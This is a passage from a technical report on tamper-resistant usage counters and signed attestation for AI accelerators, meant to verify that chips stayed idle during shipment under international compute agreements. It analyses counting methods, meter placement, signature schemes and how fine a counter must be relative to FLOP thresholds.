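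TCG acknowledges that after a sudden loss of power, Clock can show a time more than an hour earlier than one it has already reported. A computer that runs only in short sessions, each ending in a sudden power loss, can therefore show nearly the same time repeatedly.

Two other TPM records limit the damage. A flag called Safe turns off after an abrupt shutdown and stays off until the next flush, as a warning that the time may be a repeat. A separate counter, resetCount, rises each time the TPM starts afresh, and the TPM includes it in its signed statements. Together with Clock, it gives a ceiling on powered time:

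powered time ≤ rise in Clock + (rise in resetCount × T)

If Clock rises by 10 minutes and resetCount by 4, the TPM could have been on for at most 10 + (4 × 70) = 290 minutes, allowing for up to 70 unrecorded minutes per reset and provided Clock kept correct time. This limit also depends on the start-up firmware, because resetCount rises only if the firmware starts the TPM properly. A sealed accelerator could instead count power-ups in fuse memory, without relying on firmware.

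A counter can avoid losing time by saving its count as the power fails, as the DS1682 does, but the record of the whole session then depends on the capacitor that powers the save.

Another way is to round the count up after power is lost. TCG uses this for a type of user-defined counter that software can update very often. The TPM keeps the running count in working memory and saves it only at intervals, for example at every multiple of 4,096. After an abrupt shutdown, it raises the saved number to the highest value the counter could have reached before the next save. In TCG's example, 95,137 becomes 98,303. The new count may be too high, but it can't be lower than a value the TPM has already reported.

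If each step stood for a minute, that correction would add nearly 53 hours to the record. Saving at every multiple of 256, as the iPXE settings do, would keep the error to about four and a quarter hours. TCG doesn't round up Clock in the same way because people use it to tell the time and couldn't set it back if it ran ahead, but a usage meter doesn't have to match the actual time.

### Advance counting

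Rounding up repairs the count after a power cut. Advance counting avoids the need for a repair by storing each tick before the chip may use it, much as a parking meter takes the money before the parking starts. The accelerator's root of trust would carry it out in this order:

1. Power arrives. The root of trust starts, while the computing units stay off.
2. It reads the stored count and checks that the value is intact.
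3. It adds one tick and writes the new count to non-volatile memory.
4. It reads the new count back and compares it with the value it meant to write.
5. If the two match, it releases the computing units for the length of one tick.
6. Shortly before that tick expires, it stores and checks the next one. If this fails, the computing units stop when the current tick runs out.

A counter that ticks once a minute might read 500,000 when the chip receives power. The root of trust writes 500,001 before any work can begin. If somebody cuts the power after 20 seconds, the memory already holds a full minute for that session. If the chip works for two and a half minutes, the count reaches 500,003. The stored time is always at least as long as the time worked, so cutting the power does not erase any work from the count.

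The write can also fail halfway, so the root of trust should write the new value to a fresh location and keep the old one until the check succeeds. If power fails during the first write of a session, the computing units haven't started, so no use goes unrecorded. If it fails during a later write, the previous tick still covers the work done so far.

Step 2 needs more than a simple checksum when the count is on a separate memory chip, because someone could restore an old value that would still pass the check. TCG requires TPMs that keep their data on an outside chip to encrypt it, check it for changes and protect against someone restoring older data. The keys must come from a secret that never leaves the TPM, and TCG expects many manufacturers to keep that secret in fuses. The counters in protected flash are another way to meet the requirement.

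With advance counting, every power-up adds a full tick, however short the session. A ten-second check for shipping damage adds a minute to a minute counter and an hour to an hourly one. Inspections also add ticks, so if each inspection lasts less than one tick, an unused chip reads exactly one tick higher at site B than at site A. Restarts also use up memory. A chip that restarts 1,000 times in five years may need up to 1,000 fuses beyond the 43,800 for an hourly tally, and a loose power connector could waste hundreds of fuses in an afternoon.

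The more serious drawback is that an accelerator with advance counting has to shut down its computing units when its memory fails, because otherwise it could do uncounted work. When a TPM can't reach its memory, its Clock should stop advancing, but the standard doesn't require the rest of the computer to stop, which is sensible for a PC. The accelerator also has to shut down when its counter reaches its maximum, so a minute counter in the larger Microchip part could disable a healthy accelerator after four years of continuous use.

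Owners of large clusters would object to this. If one counter memory in 1,000 failed each year, an operator with 100,000 accelerators would lose about 100 a year to failures in a part that doesn't benefit its customers. A second memory would reduce the loss. The root of trust would write every tick to both memories and use the higher value after a restart. If one failed, the chip could keep running with the other and report the fault the next time its counter was read. If failures were independent and occurred at the same rate, both memories would fail in the same year in about one accelerator in a million.

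## Where the meter sits and how its reading is signed

A count that survives power cuts is useful only if the meter records all of the chip's work and an inspector can verify that the count is genuine. Both depend on where the meter is. Designers could put it on the accelerator's die (the piece of silicon that does the computing), on a second die in the same package, on the circuit board, or in a sealed enclosure around the board or the whole server. The further the meter is from the die, the easier it is to add to existing accelerators, but also to separate from them.

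### Four places for a meter

| Place | What the meter can see | Can the chip run without it? | Who must build it | Can existing chips have it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the die | Power, clocks, active cycles and operations | No, if the start-up circuit depends on it | The chip's designer | Only as a firmware update |
| In the package | Power, and the signals the main die passes on | No, if the main die refuses to start without it | The designer and the packaging company | No |
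| On the board | Power, and possibly memory contents or network traffic | Yes, if someone bypasses it or moves the chip to another board | The board's manufacturer or a specialist firm | Yes |
| In a sealed enclosure | Power and data that cross the enclosure's wall | Yes, but only after someone opens the enclosure | An outside firm | Yes |

Petrie and Aarne (2025) compare these options most fully in *Part II*, the technical volume of three reports on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEG. They consider the die the most secure place for the meter. To alter a signal that never leaves the die, an attacker would probably need advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits material on a microscopic scale. The meter is also printed as part of the chip, so nobody can divert a batch of accelerators before it is added.

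The drawback is how long this would take. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years and that older accelerators would stay useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for widespread use. An agreement that took effect next year would have to deal mostly with chips without such a meter.

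A second die in the package could hold the flash memory that the accelerator's own die can't. The accelerator would have to be designed not to start without that second die, or someone with packaging equipment could disconnect the meter and run the chip uncounted. Petrie and Aarne also consider putting the meter in the stacks of memory chips that already sit beside the processor. All leading accelerators need these stacks, and the companies that make the stacks are trying to add small processors to them. A meter there could work with accelerators from several designers.

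A meter can also go in several places on the board. A recorder like the DS1682 can monitor the power supply to the computing units. Some servers have a plug-in management module that already measures the board's power use and is easy to replace. Data passing between servers goes through a network card, which can also read the accelerator's memory directly. Petrie and Aarne warn that the management module's readings are easier to falsify because it isn't on the main data path, and that a skilled opponent might fake memory readings as they are sent to another component.

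A meter on the board stays behind when someone moves the chip to another board. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing the parts, so that they compare identifiers and stop working in a new combination. The researchers cite 2023 reports of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI data centres, so such work may well happen outside laboratories.

An enclosure protects a meter that somebody could otherwise remove. Petrie and Aarne think an enclosure that shows whether it has been opened is enough for checking past use. An enclosure that destroys the chip when opened is needed only for promises about future use. The simpler kind probably needs no battery, which makes it easier to ship.

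The enclosure can also protect the signature. Its wall could contain a conductive mesh whose electrical properties differ slightly from one enclosure to the next, and the meter could derive its secret key from those properties. Opening the wall would change them, so the meter could no longer produce a valid signature. An inspector would notice a break-in even if someone had repaired the wall perfectly.

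Cooling makes permanent enclosures difficult. An NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure wall. An enclosure used only for transport could leave out cooling, and the chips inside would soon overheat if somebody ran them at full power. Larger enclosures are quicker to design, but any repair means opening one, and one break-in gives access to every chip inside.

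Petrie and Aarne found four security devices on sale with the highest rating under the American standard for cryptographic hardware, and no public report that anyone had broken them. They still expect that states could defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. An attacker would have to defeat up to 1,000 enclosures if each accelerator in the shipment had its own, and perhaps 125 if eight shared one.

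### What the published designs would count

No published design is quite suited to showing that chips stayed unused during a shipment. The secure meters of O'Gara and colleagues come closest. Users can't change the meters' values, and a protected part of the chip can read those values and confirm where they came from. But the design allows resets in some cases, such as when the owner renews a licence to use the chip. A reset during the journey would make the two readings impossible to compare, so a meter for idle chips should either have no reset or include the number of resets in every signed reading.

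FlexHEG adds a "guarantee processor", a small separate processor that measures what the accelerator does, checks it against agreed rules and signs the result. In the version that Petrie and Aarne develop furthest, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through a part they call an interlock. This lets the system count the operations that went into a model trained on many chips:

1. Each accelerator switches off and on again to clear its memory, and its interlock starts a new session with a count of zero.
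2. When the accelerator sends data to another one, the interlock attaches its list of counts for all the accelerators that have contributed so far.
3. The receiving interlock adds any new accelerators to its own list and keeps the highest count it has seen for each.

Keeping a separate entry for each accelerator prevents double counting. Suppose one accelerator does 2,000 operations and sends its result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends the data back. If each accelerator kept only a single total, the second would send back a total of 3,000, and the first would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, it gets the correct 3,000. A list for a million accelerators takes about 30 megabytes.

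This tally shows how much computing went into a model, but it resets to zero every session, so it can't show whether a chip was used last week. A lifetime count would be a small addition, since Petrie and Aarne already want the guarantee processor to store months of logs in non-volatile memory.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares flexHEG with two other ways to meter work on the chip. One is an earlier proposal by Petrie, which spreads thousands of small security blocks across the die. Each block controls some logic that the chip needs, and holds an allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops that logic until it receives a new signed licence. Ten thousand blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each would use at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An unchanged allowance would be evidence that the chip was not used, provided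 no new licence had topped it up. According to the paper, 40,000 transistors are unlikely to leave enough room for protection against physical interference.

The other option is to adapt existing performance counters. The paper rates this option weakest against "adversarial actors" and recommends it only for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate. For international verification, it favors a guarantee processor in an enclosure. It ranks on-chip metering among the least mature of its 20 mechanisms, although treaties need metering most.

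*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a system that leaves the accelerator unchanged. Network taps copy the data entering and leaving groups of servers and send the other state only hashes of it. That state can later pick hashes at random, and the owner must then supply the original data to computers inside the facility, which repeat the work and check that it was allowed.

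Network taps could help show that a powered server did only what its owner declared. Like NVIDIA's monitoring portal, they couldn't distinguish a chip in a crate from one running in an unmonitored server, so they can't replace a counter during shipment. The draft argues that totals such as training FLOP give too little information about whether work was permitted. This limitation matters less during shipment, when any total well above zero would need explaining.

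### Cost and time

Petrie and Aarne outline a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million. They allow 2 to 10 person-years for adapting tamper-evident enclosures, 2 to 4 for studying whether existing network cards could serve as guarantee processors, and 10 to 40 for designing a new open processor. The programme also includes software to describe and judge workloads, which would take at least another 38 person-years. A counter for idle chips could work without that software. If the parts fit existing servers easily, they expect deployment in two to four years.

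Cankaya wants deployment within weeks or months, using parts that companies already make. He wants the system to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Petrie and Aarne's rough limits for an acceptable increase in cost are 1 or 2 per cent in ordinary conditions, 5 per cent if regulation requires it, and 20 per cent with strong political support. These figures are goals, since nobody yet sells either system. For a $30,000 accelerator, 1 per cent is $300, enough to buy about 80 of the small elapsed-time recorders.

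Meters on the chip and checks outside it may be less of an either-or choice than these proposals suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten list the measures in eight proposed agreements or verification plans. Four include checks on the chip, and the same four include checks outside it.

### A signed reading, step by step

The exchange depends on a key that the chip creates during manufacture. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that the chip generate its own key pair, keep the private key and release only the public key, which goes into a registry. If the factory instead generated the private key elsewhere and copied it into the chip, another copy might survive outside the chip.

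At site A, the inspector reads each chip as follows:

1. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, N.
2. The chip's root of trust reads the stored count and checks that it is intact.
3. It puts four items into a message: N, the chip's identity, the count and the firmware version.
4. It signs the message with the private key and returns both.
5. The inspector looks up the chip's identity in the registry and finds its public key.
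6. The inspector uses that key to check the signature, then checks that N is the number just sent and that the firmware version is on the approved list.

The chip returns the message M = (N, identity, count, firmware version), where N is the inspector's random number, and the signature S = Sign(private key, M). For chip 417, M might contain the count 18,204 and firmware version 3.2. At site B, the inspector sends a different random number and may receive the count 18,205 and the same firmware version. Both signatures must verify against the public key listed for chip 417.

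The inspector should send the random number to the chip on a server without a network connection. Otherwise the chip could pass the number to a registered chip elsewhere and return that chip's genuine answer.

The message shows only the firmware version the chip is running now, so it can't rule out that the owner replaced older firmware that had no meter just before arrival. Petrie and Aarne describe rollback protection, which prevents this. The chip stores a minimum firmware version and won't start anything older. If that minimum already excludes every version without a meter, the chip can't have gone back to one.

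Physical attacks can also defeat start-up checks. Briefly disturbing the supply voltage can make an unprotected chip accept firmware that the manufacturer never signed, and that firmware might undercount. A common defence is to repeat the check several times and halt start-up if the results differ.

Both states also have to trust the registry, since a false entry could make a software imitation look like a real chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party that monitors production publish its own list, so that anyone can compare them. Inspectors can store the list on their own computer and check against it offline. NVIDIA already supports this kind of check for its signed reports.

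Existing H100s have much of what a signed reading needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes secret keys that NVIDIA fuses into the chip, a start-up process that checks signed firmware, and signed reports about the chip's state. NVIDIA GPUs also reportedly contain 10 to 40 small management processors, according to Petrie and Aarne. One of them has access to everything in the GPU. NVIDIA could try to use these parts to count powered time, store the total in the InfoROM and add it to the signed report.

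A firmware update would probably be the quickest way to get signed readings from chips already in use, but only NVIDIA could provide it, because the chips reject firmware from anyone else. The count would still be stored in rewritable memory on the board. The chips' existing protections were built for cloud customers who share hardware, and don't defend the GPU against someone who can physically alter it.

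### Reading the count while the computing units stay off

Taking a reading normally switches on the whole accelerator, which adds to its power-up and time counts. A designer could avoid this by giving the root of trust and the counter's memory a separate low-power supply. Servers already work in a similar way, since their management controllers can run while the main processors are off.

The inspector would plug a hand-held reader into a small connector on the board. The reader would power the root of trust, send the random number and receive the signed count, without powering the computing units. An unused chip would then show the same count at both sites, so the allowance for the readings themselves could be zero. The low-power circuit must not be able to feed the computing units, though if it can supply only a watt or two, it couldn't run a 700-watt accelerator even if it did reach them.

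An even easier method could work like a contactless payment card. The card has no battery, and the terminal's radio field powers its chip long enough to complete a cryptographic exchange. A meter with a small antenna could be powered and read the same way through a cardboard box, though not through a metal case. At half a minute per chip, one inspector could read the whole shipment in a little over eight hours without unpacking it.

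A meter on a separate chip with its own power supply could also give a second reading when the accelerator is broken. A recorder added to an existing board could do the same, but its reading would be unsigned unless the recorder were paired with a security chip.

### Showing the difference but not the lifetime total

Lifetime counts reveal more than an inspector needs to check one journey. If 1,000 chips each show about 18,000 hours, the other state learns that they have run for about 18 million chip-hours in total, and can compare this with the owner's public statements. O'Gara and colleagues worry that leaks, or even the fear of them, could push developers to race harder. They recommend that mechanisms disclose only narrowly specified data, with the owner's knowledge and consent.

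The simplest solution is for the chip to do the subtraction. At site A, the inspector gives the chip a random session number, which it stores with its current count. At site B, the chip signs a message containing the session number and the rise in the count since then. If the owner starts a new session between the sites, its number replaces the inspector's, and the inspector notices. The chip could reveal less by signing only whether the rise was within the allowance. Petrie and Aarne want their guarantee processor to issue certificates of this kind, which state only that a rule has been met.

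A method from cryptography avoids storing the first count. The chip signs a disguised form of each count, called a commitment. It uses two public numbers, g and h, and a large prime number, p. For a count C, it picks a secret random number r and computes

K = gᶜ × hʳ (mod p)

where "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p, and the raised c is the count C. The chip signs K for the inspector and tells only the owner C and r. K alone doesn't reveal the count, because any other count could have produced the same K with a different r.

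At site B, the inspector divides the second commitment by the first, using the same remainder arithmetic. The result is g raised to C₂ − C₁, times h raised to r₂ − r₁, so it depends only on the two differences. The owner discloses these differences, and the inspector checks that they give the same result. A false difference would fail this check unless the owner could work out which power of g equals h, and nobody knows a practical way to do that on ordinary computers if the numbers are large and well chosen.

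Either method would let inspectors check every journey and storage period without learning how much the chips were used in between. But if inspectors also took readings at the start and end of every working period, they could add up the differences to get the total.

### Trusting a meter built by the other side

If the shipment consists of NVIDIA chips in the United States, Chinese inspectors may suspect that NVIDIA, an American company, has built in a secret way to lower the count. If the chips were in China, their Chinese owner would instead worry that the meter might spy on the owner's work or switch the chips off.

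To guard against spying, the owner can route all readings through equipment it controls and inspect every bit that leaves the chip. Some signature methods allow only one valid signature for each message, which leaves no room to hide extra data in the signature. A contactless meter would need more scrutiny because it has an antenna. Recording only power, with no connection to the accelerator's data, would also reduce the risk.

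Petrie and Aarne propose reassuring the inspectors by publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly selected chips. O'Gara and colleagues also favour open designs, but would publish only the mechanism's design to keep the rest of the accelerator secret.

Random selection works well if only some chips have been altered. If 100 of the 1,000 meters had been altered, a random sample of 20 would have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the manufacturer had put the same flaw into every chip, any sample would contain it, but the laboratory would have to recognise it. Cankaya points to hardware changes that researchers made by altering the distribution of impurities in the silicon. These changes added no components and left the layout the same, so they would be hard to see even with an electron microscope.

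Petrie and Aarne suggest using FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be configured after manufacture, as another way to make hidden changes harder. Their regular structure may be easier to inspect, and the parties can publish the configuration. If the meter accepts updates, a set number of the parties should have to sign each update, so that neither the manufacturer nor one government can secretly change how the meter counts.

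Cankaya thinks researchers should largely give up trying to make general-purpose processors or AI accelerators that two rival states both trust. He notes that people working on nuclear arms control tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics and failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips. This is a strong argument against a guarantee processor that analyses workloads, but a weaker one against a power-up counter, which is about as simple as a useful chip can be. The signing circuit is more complicated, so the parties might prefer a plain counter that inspectors read in person.

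Cankaya proposes that each side use devices it trusts and that the two sides compare results. The only parts both sides must trust are simple ones, such as a fibre-optic splitter that sends the same light to two devices. For the shipment, each state could put its own power recorder into the sealed enclosure, connected to the same cable. They would compare the two counts and use the higher one, so a recorder that secretly missed some use would gain its maker nothing. A recorder that counted too much could cause a false accusation, but the owner's recorder would show a lower count and the parties would have to investigate.

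Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar arrangement of three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which vote when they disagree. They acknowledge that this may make it easier for one compromised processor to sabotage the accelerator. Recorders that only measure the power supply don't create that risk, because they can't stop the chip. But this also means the chip can run after someone disconnects them, so they depend on the enclosure.

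### NVIDIA's objection to built-in controls

NVIDIA has publicly opposed building controls into its chips. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that NVIDIA GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". China's internet regulator had questioned the company days earlier about alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Reber argued that such features would damage trust in American technology and that hackers could exploit them. He also cited the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s to give the government access to encrypted phone calls. O'Gara and colleagues cite the same chip as a warning, because concerns about privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use.

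A meter that only counts is neither a backdoor nor a kill switch in the usual sense, because it gives nobody access to the owner's data and no outsider can use it to stop the chip. Reber's post supports tools for diagnosis and performance monitoring that work with the user's knowledge and consent. A reading that the owner requests and passes on would fit this description, and NVIDIA's black-box clock already records something similar.

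Part of the objection still applies. Reber contrasted optional software the user controls with permanent hardware the user can't, and a usage meter is evidence only if its owner can't switch it off. With advance counting, the chip must also stop when the meter fails. No government could trigger that stop remotely through the meter, but an attacker who managed to damage the counter's memory could disable the accelerator. A passive recorder in an enclosure avoids this problem, and an outside company could add it without NVIDIA's help.

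## How fine the counter must be

Even a signed counter that nobody can reset may miss some work if a session ends before a tick is complete or the power fails before the count is saved. Whether this matters depends on how much computing fits into the missing time. An unrecorded hour is negligible on one accelerator but may not be on 100,000.

### A bound on unrecorded work

The calculation needs five numbers. N is the number of chips, and k is the number of sessions in which each chip had power between the two readings. In each session, at most τ seconds go unrecorded. P is the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and u is its utilisation, the fraction of the peak that the work reaches. Each chip then has at most k × τ unrecorded seconds and does P × u operations in each of them, so the hidden work of the whole fleet is at most

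H = N × k × τ × P × u

The peak speed is easy to get wrong. NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for an H100 using BF16, a common 16-bit number format, but that figure assumes "sparsity", meaning the chip can skip half of the multiplications because they involve zeros. Without sparsity, the speed is half as high, according to a footnote in an early data sheet (NVIDIA, 2024). Lockwood's reference notes on the H100 list both figures, with 989.4 trillion for ordinary ("dense") arithmetic.

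With P = 989 × 10¹² and a utilisation of 0.4, which is realistic for a well-run training job, one unrecorded hour on one H100 is

989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

For 100,000 chips, the same hour comes to 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. This is 14 times the draft agreement's monitoring threshold and more than its limit on further training of existing models.

These values of P and u give an estimate rather than a maximum. The figures for the shipment of 1,000 chips assumed 8-bit numbers and half of peak speed, which gives 2.5 times as much work per hour as this estimate. An H100 using 8-bit numbers at its full peak would do five times as much. No training job runs at full peak, so the inspected party would call that assumption unfair, but nobody can exceed it. The parties could use it to set limits, and use a realistic utilisation to judge what probably happened.

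They also have to agree on N. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out one large training run. So if an owner has ten shipments of 5,000 chips in transit in the same fortnight, inspectors should set N to 50,000.

The same paper describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check it, and the owner then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. That account should include H, the work that the counters could have missed.

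### Faster chips and different thresholds

A counter that is fine enough for an H100 may be too coarse for its successors. NVIDIA gives dense speeds for its current Rubin GPU in three formats suitable for training. The table uses 0.4 utilisation throughout, although this may be harder to reach with the smaller formats, because memory and network connections have to keep up with faster arithmetic.

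| | H100, 16-bit | Rubin, 16-bit | Rubin, 8-bit | Rubin, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, in 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 0.989 | 4 | 17.5 | 35 |
| One hour on one chip, in FLOP | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 5.8 × 10¹⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 5.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| One hour on 100,000 chips, in FLOP | 1.4 × 10²³ | 5.8 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |

By these figures, 100,000 Rubin GPUs working with 4-bit numbers could do about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in one unrecorded hour. Scher and colleagues cite about the same amount for the entire training of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which would reach the draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in an hour of 8-bit work.

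Thresholds vary even more than chips do. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the threshold in the EU AI Act is 10²⁵, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois law covers integer as well as floating-point operations and takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does New York's. None of the three state laws caps training. According to KPMG, their core requirement is that large developers publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

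A treaty could set its limits much lower or somewhat higher. The bans that Koopmanschap and Barten collected run from 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues to 10²⁷ in two other 2025 proposals, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. Those two would also cap a cluster's speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second respectively. A usage counter can't check a speed cap because it doesn't record which chips were connected.

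The next table uses the formula in reverse to show how long each of 100,000 chips would have to work unrecorded for the fleet to reach each threshold.

| Threshold in FLOP | Where it applies | H100, 16-bit | Rubin, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 4 minutes | 14 seconds |
| 10²³ | The draft's limit on further training | 42 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
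| 10²⁴ | The draft's ban on new training | 7 hours | 24 minutes |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act; licensing in the proposals by Miotti and Aguirre | 70 hours | 4 hours |
| 10²⁶ | California, New York and Illinois | 29 days | 40 hours |
| 10²⁷ | Bans in the proposals by Miotti and Aguirre | 293 days | 17 days |

Almost any counter that keeps its value would be fine enough for the state laws. At a threshold of 10²², an hourly counter that drops partial hours would be useless for a fleet this large.

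Hidden work can also bring a model to a threshold by adding to declared training. Latham & Watkins explain that the Illinois total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, and Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes California's total in the same way. If a developer has declared a run of 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, another 5 × 10²⁴ brings the total to 10²⁶. 100,000 H100s could do that much in 35 unrecorded hours, and 100,000 Rubin GPUs could do it in two.

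The thresholds may fall. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the computing needed for dangerous capabilities, which would require lower limits to keep covering them. In December 2026, the forum user backslashN (2026) cited Anthropic's statement that most of its frontier models that year had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and argued in *backslashN's Shortform* that this was bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user replied that the strongest models could still have used more, since the statement covered only "most" of them.

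American politicians are arguing about a lower threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported that a draft federal bill written by Anthropic would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this is about 100 times below the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If the threshold were ten times lower, the counter could miss only a tenth as much running time. A counter built into hardware may have to work for years, so its designers should plan for lower thresholds than today's.

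### Rounding matters more than tick length

Suppose a counter has a tick of one hour and drops any unfinished hour when the power goes off. A two-week journey has room for about 336 sessions of just under an hour each, and none of them would raise the count. For 100,000 H100s this gives

H = 100,000 × 336 × 1.4 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

before subtracting the time lost in starting up. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the fleet could do twelve times as much while its counters stood still.

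Shortening the tick does not by itself reduce the time a chip can run unrecorded. If a period of length T consists of sessions just shorter than one tick, τ, there are about T ÷ τ of them. The unrecorded time per chip is then (T ÷ τ) × τ = T, the whole period, whatever the tick. If the tick were ten minutes instead of an hour, the owner could still hide two weeks of use, but would need 2,016 sessions rather than 336.

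In practice shorter ticks do help, because the server must start and load the model before each session can do useful work. If startup takes s seconds and a tick lasts τ seconds, the useful share of each session is 1 − s ÷ τ. With a five-minute startup, this is 92 per cent for an hourly tick, half for a ten-minute tick and nothing for a five-minute tick. But startup time depends on the owner's equipment and software, and an inspector shouldn't have to rely on it staying slow.

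Rounding to the nearest hour has the same fault as rounding down. Sessions of just under 30 minutes would leave no record, and 672 of them fit into two weeks.

Advance counting removes the problem because the chip must add each tick to the count before it can run for that tick. The 336 short sessions would then raise the count by 336, and shorter sessions would only make it rise faster. In the formula, τ becomes zero, so H is zero for any tick length. An hourly counter that rounds up is therefore better evidence than a ten-minute counter that rounds down.

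If a chip already has a counter that rounds down, an inspector can use a reliable count of power-ups, such as a TPM's resetCount, to limit how much time could have gone unrecorded. With one power-up between the readings (k = 1), each chip's counter can have missed at most one hour, and the most work that could be hidden across the fleet drops from 4.8 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. That limit is low enough to check compliance with the draft's ban but not with its lower thresholds.

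### Setting the allowance

Even with advance counting, the inspector accepts some powered time as harmless. An owner who used this whole allowance for training instead of testing could do N × A × P × u FLOP, where N is the number of chips, A is the allowance per chip in seconds, P is each chip's peak FLOP per second, and u is the fraction of that peak achieved. The allowance should therefore be no longer than an honest owner needs to handle the chips.

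The table lists the main legitimate reasons for the counter to rise. The durations are plausible values for planning, and the parties should time the procedures on their own equipment before setting an allowance. Burn-in means running hardware at full load for a long time so that weak parts fail early.

| Cause | Powered time per chip | Energy of an H100 | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading with a separate low-power supply | None for the computing units | Almost none | No allowance |
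| Two readings through a host | 5 to 20 minutes in total | 6 to 23 Wh at idle | Allow the time that inspectors measured |
| Check for shipping damage | 5 to 30 minutes | 6 to 35 Wh at idle | Allow only for chips named in advance |
| Acceptance test under load | 1 to 4 hours | 0.7 to 2.8 kWh | Do it after the second reading |
| Burn-in | 1 to 3 days | 17 to 50 kWh | Do it before the first reading or after the second |

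On an hourly counter, a ten-minute check uses a full one-hour tick, so the chip could have worked for another 50 minutes without raising the count again. Across 100,000 chips, those 50 minutes amount to 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. With a one-minute tick, the allowance for the check can closely match its actual length.

An energy counter can separate an hourly counter's harmless ticks from suspicious ones. An H100 that idles at 70 watts for five minutes uses about 6 watt-hours, and one that works at 700 watts for an hour uses 700. An hourly counter that rounds up would rise by one tick in both cases, but the energy differs by a factor of 120, far more than measured sensor errors.

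An energy limit can also be tighter than a time limit. Six watt-hours would keep an H100 at full power for only about 30 seconds. If 100,000 chips are each allowed five minutes with no energy limit, they can do about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, just over the draft's monitoring threshold. Adding a limit of 6 watt-hours per chip cuts this to about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The total stays below the threshold even if the chips use 8-bit numbers at full peak speed, which gives five times as many operations for the same energy.

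Measuring energy works well for crated chips because they should use none. Wasil and colleagues think that energy measurements for a whole data centre may reveal only large violations, and measuring a single chip that idles in a running server has a similar problem on a smaller scale. The chip uses 23.5 kilowatt-hours over two weeks, and a 5 per cent error in that figure is about 1.2 kilowatt-hours, enough to cover the extra energy it would use in almost two hours at full power. For 100,000 chips, that uncertainty corresponds to about 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, so inspectors would need a work counter as well.

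The parties should also limit the average rise across a fleet. Suppose each chip is allowed ten minutes, but legitimate readings use only four on average. If a fleet averages nine and a half minutes, every chip could still pass, even though something other than readings probably used the extra time. A limit of, say, five minutes on the fleet average would catch this. The time used on each journey should also count towards a yearly limit, because work done on separate journeys can go into the same model.

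### Reading part of a fleet

Inspectors can read every chip in a shipment of 1,000, but reading 100,000 might take weeks. If someone misused a fraction f of a large fleet, a random sample of n chips misses all of the misused ones with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. To find at least one with 95 per cent probability, the inspector needs

(1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For f = 1 per cent, this gives n = 299. n hardly depends on fleet size if the fleet is much larger than the sample. For the shipment of 1,000, where 1 per cent is ten chips, 258 readings are enough.

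But one per cent isn't always a suitable target. In a fleet of 100,000 H100s, it means 1,000 chips, which could do about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP in two weeks. That is below the draft's ban and far above its monitoring threshold. The sample has to match the smallest group of chips that could break the rule:

| Threshold in FLOP | H100s needed for two weeks | Random readings needed among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
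| 10²⁴ | About 2,090 | About 140 |
| 10²³ | About 209 | About 1,400 |
| 10²² | About 21 | About 13,300 |

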